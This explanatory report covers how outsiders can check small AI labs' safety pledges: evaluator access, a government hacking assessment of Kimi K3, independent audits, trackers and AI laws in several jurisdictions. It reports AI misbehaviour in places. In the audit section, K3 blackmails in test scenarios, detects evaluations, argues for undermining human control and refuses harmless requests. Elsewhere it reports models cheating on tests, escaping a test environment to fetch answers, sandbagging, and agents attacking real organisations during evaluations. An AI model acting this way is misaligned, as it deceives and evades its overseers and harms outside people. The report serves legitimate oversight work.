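The level of access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Naver's promise to reassess its systems every three months concerns what its staff do, so only someone who can see the company's records could confirm it. An evaluator would need the unfiltered build of Kimi K3.1 Pro to check Moonshot's claim about the model's data filter.

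Open weights give everyone white-box access, so researchers can examine a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot more thoroughly than most of OpenAI's. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that such access has proved the most useful kind for finding harmful behaviour and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evidence comes from open models, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed one.

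The drawback is that researchers get the weights when everybody else does. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible", so an evaluator who finds a serious problem after release can do little more than warn people. A lab that publishes weights therefore has a stronger reason than a closed lab to give evaluators access before release.

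Outside evaluators also need enough time. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access, the most generous of which gives evaluators more than 20 working days. It suggests this level for models much more capable than their predecessors, when the decision to release depends on the results. GLM-5.3 was such a model, at least at hacking, but Z.ai's entire planned delay was about ten working days.

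Labs sometimes object that early access could leak their weights, while evaluators worry that labs will train on their test questions. A recent experiment suggests that both the weights and the questions can be kept private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden. After both parties approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights went into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run. The model was small and the questions covered general safety, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a long hacking test. Still, it gives labs less reason to refuse outside tests on the grounds that their weights must stay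 private.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The model had launched a week earlier, and its weights were due four days later. The institutes used two main tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built by Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches toward a working attack. The last stage is full code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

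The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
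| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the top two |

The 76% figure is rounded from 76.2% in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. When K3 came out, it overtook GLM-5.2 as the most capable open model at hacking, but it was still far behind the best closed models.

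K3's 32% consists entirely of partial credit, since it never reached full code execution. That is reassuring, though with 41 tasks its true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. The network result is less precise, since one success in ten attempts fits a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. It was still enough for the agencies to conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network.

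K3's average of 17 steps is about half of the total, but TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. So K3 typically stopped with more than half of the work still to do.

The agencies call their assessment preliminary and acknowledge its limits. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, though they don't explain the difficulty. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had put there on purpose.

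The agencies switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most that those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench therefore measures a difference in ability. The difference in what an ordinary criminal could get from each model is probably smaller, and a criminal might even get more from K3.

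Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised, according to *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). It seems unlikely that the company had given UK AISI the weights in advance, because the institute said on 17 July that it would run its fuller tests on K3 once the weights were public. Those tests include 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, and would give a much firmer estimate than ExploitBench alone. By 25 November, four months after the release, UK AISI had listed no such follow-up among its posts. An outsider who cites the July assessment should therefore keep the word "preliminary".

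### Audits after the weights are out

Governments have published detailed tests of only a few models from small labs, which leaves most of the work to volunteers and companies. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) says that independent studies of open models "barely exist". Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for the study itself and had some interest in finding a gap to fill, but the claim seems fair. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues wrote *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) because Moonshot had released that model without any safety evaluation, which most people would expect the developer to provide.

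Agarwal's audit of K3 shows that one person can do a lot with public access, but that the results can be hard to interpret. It covers behaviour the government agencies had left out, such as honesty and willingness to cause harm. Agarwal tested K3 both through Moonshot's own service and as downloaded weights running on another company's computers.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
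| Resorts to blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score on MASK | 94% | 51% |
| Argues for undermining human control when asked to | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

These differences are very large for what is supposed to be one model. A filter on Moonshot's service, which returned blank answers to most of the harmless prompts in one test, explains part of them. But Agarwal also ran the service with K3's step-by-step reasoning on and the weights with it off, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the filter and how much from the reasoning.

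K3 also tended to recognise that it was being tested. Agarwal read 100 transcripts by hand, and in every one K3 explicitly identified the scenario as an evaluation. A model might behave better when it detects a test, so the low blackmail figure may understate how often K3 would resort to blackmail in real use. But detecting the test didn't reliably prevent bad behaviour. On the released weights, K3 recognised the blackmail test in 91% of runs and still failed about a quarter of them.

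The audit has obvious weaknesses. One person designed it and did the hand-checking, and it used single requests with default settings, so it is weak evidence of how K3 behaves as an agent with tools. In its favour, the logs are public and Agarwal invited Moonshot to reply, though Moonshot had not replied when the audit came out. The audit's most useful lesson is that when a lab promises that "our model" refuses dangerous requests, an outsider should ask whether the lab means the service or the download, and test that one.

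Cheating by models affects outside tests as well as labs' own. In August 2026, according to Last Week in AI, the company Frontier Security said that K3 had looked for a way out of its test environment, found a leak and fetched the answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July.

### Trackers that follow many models

Some outside evaluators run the same tests on many models and repeat them as new models appear. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform began with models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and summarises the results in risk indices that readers can follow over time.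 Concordia created the platform because, in its view, labs' own assessments don't follow a common standard and one-off outside tests miss changes.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers the main trends. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

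Both announcements could be right if models became dangerous faster than their safeguards improved. But the sharp rise coincided with a new version of the platform, so a reader should check whether Concordia rescored the older models by the new method before attributing the whole rise to changes in the models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does similar work in the United States. By late November 2026 it had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, all with private test questions. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on a new independent tracker, apparently this one.

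Trackers help outsiders compare a small lab with its rivals and notice when a new model is worse than the last one. They are less useful for judging whether a lab has kept a pledge, because few labs have promised a particular score on anyone else's test. A lab could change that by promising, for example, that no new model will do worse than its predecessor on a named tracker. Cohere's "bright line" against regressions would be much easier to check in that form.

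### Which small labs have let evaluators in early

Nearly all the well-documented examples of testing before release come from large US companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions saved during development) since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had access to pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol for the assessment listed in its *Scheming research*.

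Small and new labs have provided little evidence from outside evaluators. Z.ai has not named the security partners it promised for GLM-5.3, and xAI deleted its account of UK AISI's tests from Grok 4's model card. There is no sign that outsiders tested Kimi K3 before its launch, and neither G42 nor Magic has shown that an outsider tested one of its models before release.

There is no known public account of a named evaluator testing a model from DeepSeek, Naver, Cohere or Mistral before its launch either. Such testing may still have happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that even Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. The labs that signed the Seoul commitments promised to consider outside results "as appropriate", so the verdict for them is "cannot be checked".

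Even when a lab names its outside evaluator, the review may not be independent, because the lab usually chooses who tests its model, what they see and when they must finish. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that more companies were commissioning outside evaluations but called the reviews "far from independent".

An outsider can ask a lab whether it commissioned outside testing before release, which organisations did the testing, and which risks they tested for. A question in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) covers these points and makes a good template. In its answer, OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that they had received early checkpoints and the final candidates of its o3 model. A small lab could answer in two lines, though it would also help to know how many days the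 testers had and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model can't show whether a lab follows its own procedures, so a few evaluators have begun to look at internal records. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set out to judge the risk from AI agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, but no small lab took part.

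METR also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR saw beyond the public text: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see, so that readers know where they still have to trust METR.

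Two companies went further. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

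Anthropic's arrangement seems better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about, because an evaluator who can look around like an employee may notice a skipped test or an ignored warning. OpenAI's uses four evaluators with different skills, so a single organisation's blind spots or friendships matter less. But an agreed scope could keep all four away from the same problem. In both cases the company invited the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

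Few small labs could host six outsiders, and most don't need to. METR's review of the Anthropic report is a better model for them, because it mainly required documents and written answers. G42 could give an auditor the dates and results of its six-monthly reports, and Naver could do the same for its quarterly assessments. A one-page letter from the auditor would then let readers reclassify those claims from "cannot be checked" to "kept" or "broken".

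### Bias

CAISI is part of the US government, which was in open dispute with Chinese AI companies when CAISI tested Kimi K3. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

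It's hard to say which way such a bias would push. An official who wanted a ban would make K3 look dangerous, while one who wanted to show that America was winning would make it look weak. The assessment could serve either aim, since it found that K3 was well behind and lacked effective safeguards.

Outsiders can check the ExploitBench figures, which is a better reason to accept them than the agencies' good intentions. ExploitBench and K3's weights are public, so Moonshot or anyone else can repeat the test and embarrass the agencies if they got it wrong. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 also gives the same scores for K3 and GLM-5.2, to the decimal place. Z.ai probably copied them or took them from the same source, so this isn't a second measurement, but it shows that a Chinese rival was willing to publish numbers that made its own earlier model look poor. The network test is harder to repeat,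 so the involvement of a second government matters more there. Chatham House argues that UK AISI has the technical credibility to play this role, though Chatham House is also British and so isn't a neutral judge of a British institution.

Warnings from competitors call for a different kind of care. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused" one was shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and loses business to open ones. The warning is based on UK AISI's finding that the best open models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The finding doesn't depend on Clark, so a reader can accept it without adopting Clark's wording.

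### Cost

The computing cost of an outside test can be low. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, which a university group or any lab that has raised money to train a model could afford.

People cost far more, because experts have to build the simulated networks, read the transcripts and work out how to get the best from an unfamiliar model. UK AISI skipped some of this last step for the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

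Running evaluations safely adds to their cost. During a routine hacking evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since had to tighten its test environment. Because this happened even at a well-funded government institute, a volunteer with a rented server should consider the risks carefully before running an attack benchmark. Volunteers can also lose access to the tools they rely on. After the K3 audit sent biology test questions to OpenAI's models, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use.

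A small lab can avoid much of this burden by going to an institute that already has the tests and a secure place to run them. The lab would need to lend the model for a few weeks, assign someone to answer questions, and accept a later launch. The delay is likely to be the biggest drawback, especially for a lab whose rivals release a new model every month or two.

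## Finding which laws in Europe, Korea and the United States reach the lab

An outside evaluator usually needs the lab's permission to see anything that isn't public. A regulator can demand answers, but only from a lab that its law covers, and the main AI laws leave out many small labs. Four facts settle most cases:

1. Where does the lab offer the model? In the EU a download counts as much as a paid service, so a lab with no European office can still have duties there.
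2. How much computation went into training? The EU adds duties above 10²⁵ operations. Korea, California and New York do so above 10²⁶.
3. How much revenue does the lab have? California and New York reserve their heaviest duties and their fines for developers with more than $500 million a year.
4. Are the weights open, and under what licence? The EU exempts some open models from some of its duties.

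The first and last facts are usually public. Private companies often don't publish their revenue, but press estimates are normally good enough to tell whether it is anywhere near $500 million. Finding out how much computation a lab used for training takes more work.

### Estimating the training computation

For each token it trains on, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives the usual estimate:

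training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula takes active parameters, the ones the model uses on any single token. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so using the total would overstate their training compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in all, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. With that figure in the formula, K3 would seem to cross the EU line after only 0.6 trillion tokens, far too early.

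GLM-5.3 reportedly has about 40 billion active parameters out of 753 billion. The table shows how many tokens a model of that size, and two others, would need to reach each legal threshold.

| Active parameters | 10²³ (EU, general-purpose model) | 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 10²⁶ (Korea, California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.8 trillion | 83 trillion | 833 trillion |
| 40 billion | 0.4 trillion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
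| 100 billion | 0.2 trillion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |

Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens of training data for GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size. If GLM-5.3 builds on the same training run, that run took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

GLM-5.3 may still exceed the threshold, because that run is only the first stage of training. Labs then fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning, in which it produces huge numbers of practice answers. The EU threshold covers cumulative computation, and the California and New York laws expressly include both later stages. GLM-5.3 would cross 10²⁵ if Z.ai's later training used nearly half as much computation as the first run, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

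The 10²⁶ line is much easier to judge, because GLM-5.3 would need about fifteen times the computation of that first run to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If most of Anthropic's models fall below the line, probably very few models from small labs will reach it, however capable they are.

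### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest of these laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lab has placed a model on the EU market once people there can get it through a download, a cloud service or an application. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Any recent flagship model from Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek easily meets both criteria.

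The provider of such a model has five basic duties:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

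A lab with an open model can be exempt from the first, second and fifth of these requirements, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary. To qualify, it has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

The smaller Flash version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the MIT licence, which should qualify as free. The full model's licence is more doubtful because it includes a security review for the largest companies. A licence that restricts some users is arguably not free. If so, Z.ai needs a European representative and documentation for the full model, even though anyone can download it.

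The exemption also does not apply if the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. The provider then has to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

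A lab can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Seoul definition of "frontier AI" leaves room for a similar argument, but here the Commission decides whether it succeeds. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That power matters for models such as GLM-5.3, which may be below the computation threshold and still hack nearly as well as the leading models.

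The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, but not Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which came out in the summer of 2026.

### The Code of Practice

Labs can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The European Commission lists Cohere and Mistral as signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Naver, G42 and Magic are not on the list. A lab that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must explain to the Commission why its own methods are good enough.

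Signing the Code could matter a good deal for Cohere, whose safety framework scored lowest in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. They explain that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. As a signatory, Cohere would have to write a fuller framework if it trained a model with systemic risk, but the safety chapter would otherwise require little of it.

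### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, sets out its four main powers. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), test a model or have others test it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines (Article 101), including for misleading answers and refusing access to a model.

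The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any lab with a turnover below €500 million. For a lab with a turnover of €50 million, that would be 30% of a year's sales. A fine that large is unlikely, because *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that penalties take account of the size of small and medium-sized firms.

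Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This is one of the few ways a lab's voluntary promise can become a legal duty, and it could suit a small lab that would rather propose its own terms than receive an order.

The Commission sent its first formal requests soon after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than thirty companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators,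 what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release.

Small and foreign labs may well have received these requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published the training summary or had ignored informal questions, but had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. She didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot or Z.ai was among them. A lab could settle this by saying whether it received a request and when it replied.

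The public inquiries concern large American labs. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The answer will also affect small labs, because it will help determine whether the Commission can investigate what they do before a release.

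There is no public record of the Commission fining a small lab or restricting its model. One reason to expect slow progress is that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Another is that an order to withdraw a model is much less effective when its weights are open. The Commission could tell a lab to stop offering the weights in Europe, and perhaps stop cloud companies from hosting them, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

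Outsiders can report a case to the AI Office themselves. According to Mätzler, the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so it benefits when they take the rules seriously. A missing training summary would make a good first complaint, because anyone can check whether a lab has published the summary.

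### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the act covers "high-impact" uses, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI.

The safety duties are the closest match to most pledges. They apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The operator may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and must report to the science ministry. The ministry has also issued detailed guidelines, but another law firm, Baker Botts, notes that they aren't binding.

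Among small labs, this law should matter most to Naver, whose home market is Korea. Naver earns billions of dollars a year, but the law's threshold depends on computation, not revenue, and Naver has announced no model near 10²⁶ operations. Its promise to reassess its systems every three months therefore remains voluntary, though the transparency rules apply to its chatbots.

Korea's enforcement is light for now. The US government's International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. A critique from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry's aim of an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The fines are also small, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000). An outsider who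 finds no Korean penalty against a lab in 2026 therefore learns almost nothing about whether the lab followed the rules.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that belongs to a big corporate group can therefore count as large even if it sells very little itself. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out different duties for large frontier developers and other frontier developers.

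| | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
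| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also banned on whether the developer follows its framework |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens most of the middle column, since the state can't use this law to fine a smaller developer that files no report. Whistleblower protection is stronger because employees can go to court themselves, and a judge can order the company to pay their legal fees.

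The law can make a large developer's voluntary framework nearly binding, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking it. A framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" would be hard to violate, so the law gives lawyers a reason to include such wording.

The 30-day rule is more useful to outsiders because anyone can check whether a lab has published a justification for a material change. xAI arguably made such a change when it removed both numerical limits from its framework in June 2026, and if it counts as a large frontier developer, it owed the public a justification.

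New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined large developers by their spending on computation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Later violations can cost up to $3 million.

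The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's law in a few useful ways. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Large developers must register with a new state office and renew every two years, and the office will publish a list of registered developers. The law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a foreign lab can't avoid it just by staying abroad.

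These laws cover almost none of the small labs. GLM-5.3 was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Magic would probably have too little revenue to qualify even if it trained a large enough model. Naver has enough revenue but apparently hasn't trained a model with enough computation. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

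Federal action could narrow or widen the reach of US law. A presidential order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, so anyone relying on these two state laws should check that they are still in force. Just Security describes proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese models, and argues instead for testing every sufficiently capable model, foreign or domestic, before it can enter the US market. Such a rule would reach Moonshot and Z.ai far more directly than either state's law does.

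### What the public can see

A lab may comply fully with a law without publishing anything. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California, where developers put their reports online, with the EU, where similar information goes to regulators.

| Law | Anyone can see | Only the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content; list of Code signatories | Technical documentation, incident reports, answers to formal requests |
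| Korea's AI Basic Act | Notices that a product uses generative AI | Reports on how operators of high-performance AI manage risk |
| California's SB 53 | Model reports; large developers' frameworks; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Individual incident reports; large developers' assessments of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of documents, with the yearly summary from 2028; list of registered large developers | The same kinds of reports |

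Developers can black out parts of the documents that California and New York require them to publish, for instance to protect trade secrets, but they normally have to describe what they removed and why. The EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a lab's model is on the list, outsiders can tell that the stricter duties apply without estimating how much computation was used to train it.

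Even regulators don't see everything. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety claims depend on decisions that labs don't have to disclose, such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would leave each lab free to make them as it likes. This would help with Moonshot's hacking test, for example, where a regulator could see every score and still not know why Moonshot thought so few problems were enough.

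### Treating a broken pledge as deception

A lab that no AI law covers might still be subject to ordinary laws against misleading customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily keep them. In 2024, the FTC brought several cases over exaggerated claims about what AI products could do.

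The same reasoning could apply to a lab that advertises outside safety tests and never arranges any. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. It could plausibly show this for a bank that picked a model because of its safety testing, but would find it much harder for a hobbyist who downloaded free weights. The FTC would also find it harder to pursue a lab that only said it "planned" to do something, as xAI did with its late update.

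The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule that could cover safety pledges. A company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it says it follows, if the commitment is firm and "capable of being verified". The promise at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025 seems firm enough. But the company must also have told customers that it was bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed the Seoul commitments, and the directive doesn't protect business customers.

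California now bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith and limit their penalties to large developers, and New York's creates no right for private citizens to sue. Both leave other laws intact, so an attorney general could still try consumer law against a smaller lab. A cautious lawyer may respond to such bans by advising a lab to publish less about its risks, because silence is harder to call misleading.

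The FTC cases above concerned privacy and product performance, so a court might not treat a pledge about catastrophic risk the same way. An outsider should search the case lists of the FTC and the state attorneys general before saying that nobody has brought a case over such a pledge. Deception law could be used to enforce a pledge, but labs have little reason to fear it yet.

### The UAE, India, Japan and Canada

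By the end of 2025, none of these four countries had a general law requiring AI labs to test for severe risks. Governments are still writing rules, so anyone assessing a lab there should check for newer ones.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025. The government can investigate harmful uses, give guidance and ask companies to cooperate, but the law has no fines. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely on voluntary measures and existing laws. Both countries have AI safety institutes that can ask a lab for access but can't compel it.

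Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Canada's safety institute can ask Cohere to share a model but can't require it to. The privacy commissioner can compel evidence, but only about personal data.

The UAE published an AI charter in 2024, but it isn't binding. The government is also a poor outside check on G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. The US government may have more leverage, because G42 needs American licences to buy advanced chips. It approved a large purchase in November 2025 with conditions on security and reporting. Those conditions are mainly meant to keep the chips from unauthorised users, so they wouldn't show whether G42 had carried out the yearly safety audit it promised.

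## What Chinese regulators require and what outsiders can see

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai face more binding rules at home than most small American labs do. A Chinese lab needs official clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public, however small its revenue or its training run. But the clearance mainly covers the content of the chatbot's answers, and outsiders see little of the evidence behind it.

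### Registration before a public launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means any general chatbot, needs a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator.

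There are four steps:

1. The lab tests its service, or hires an assessor to do so.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office reviews the file, can try the model itself, and passes the case to the national regulator.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the lab displays the model's name and registration number in its app.

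TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests in 2024. The tester puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These are numerical conditions for release, which most company frameworks lack.

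But the conditions are about content. TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list has no separate entries for hacking or biological weapons, so a model could pass easily and still be good at writing exploits.

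The rules also exempt anyone who develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Uploading weights to a foreign site such as Hugging Face probably doesn't count as offering a service in China, so a lab's registration covers its app but not the files that people download. The app and the downloaded model can behave very differently, as Agarwal found when testing both versions of Kimi K3.

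An outsider can check whether a service is on the CAC's list, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. The list names each service and company but gives no test scores. A lab's claim that it registered its chatbot can therefore get the verdict "kept", while a claim that the chatbot did well in the assessment gets "cannot be checked".

### Labels and incident reports

Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content, to limit deepfakes and fraud. Services must put a visible label on material that could mislead users, and the file's metadata must identify the company that produced it. This is the easiest of the Chinese rules for an outsider to check, because anyone with access to the app can generate an image and inspect the file. But someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them can leave the labels out.

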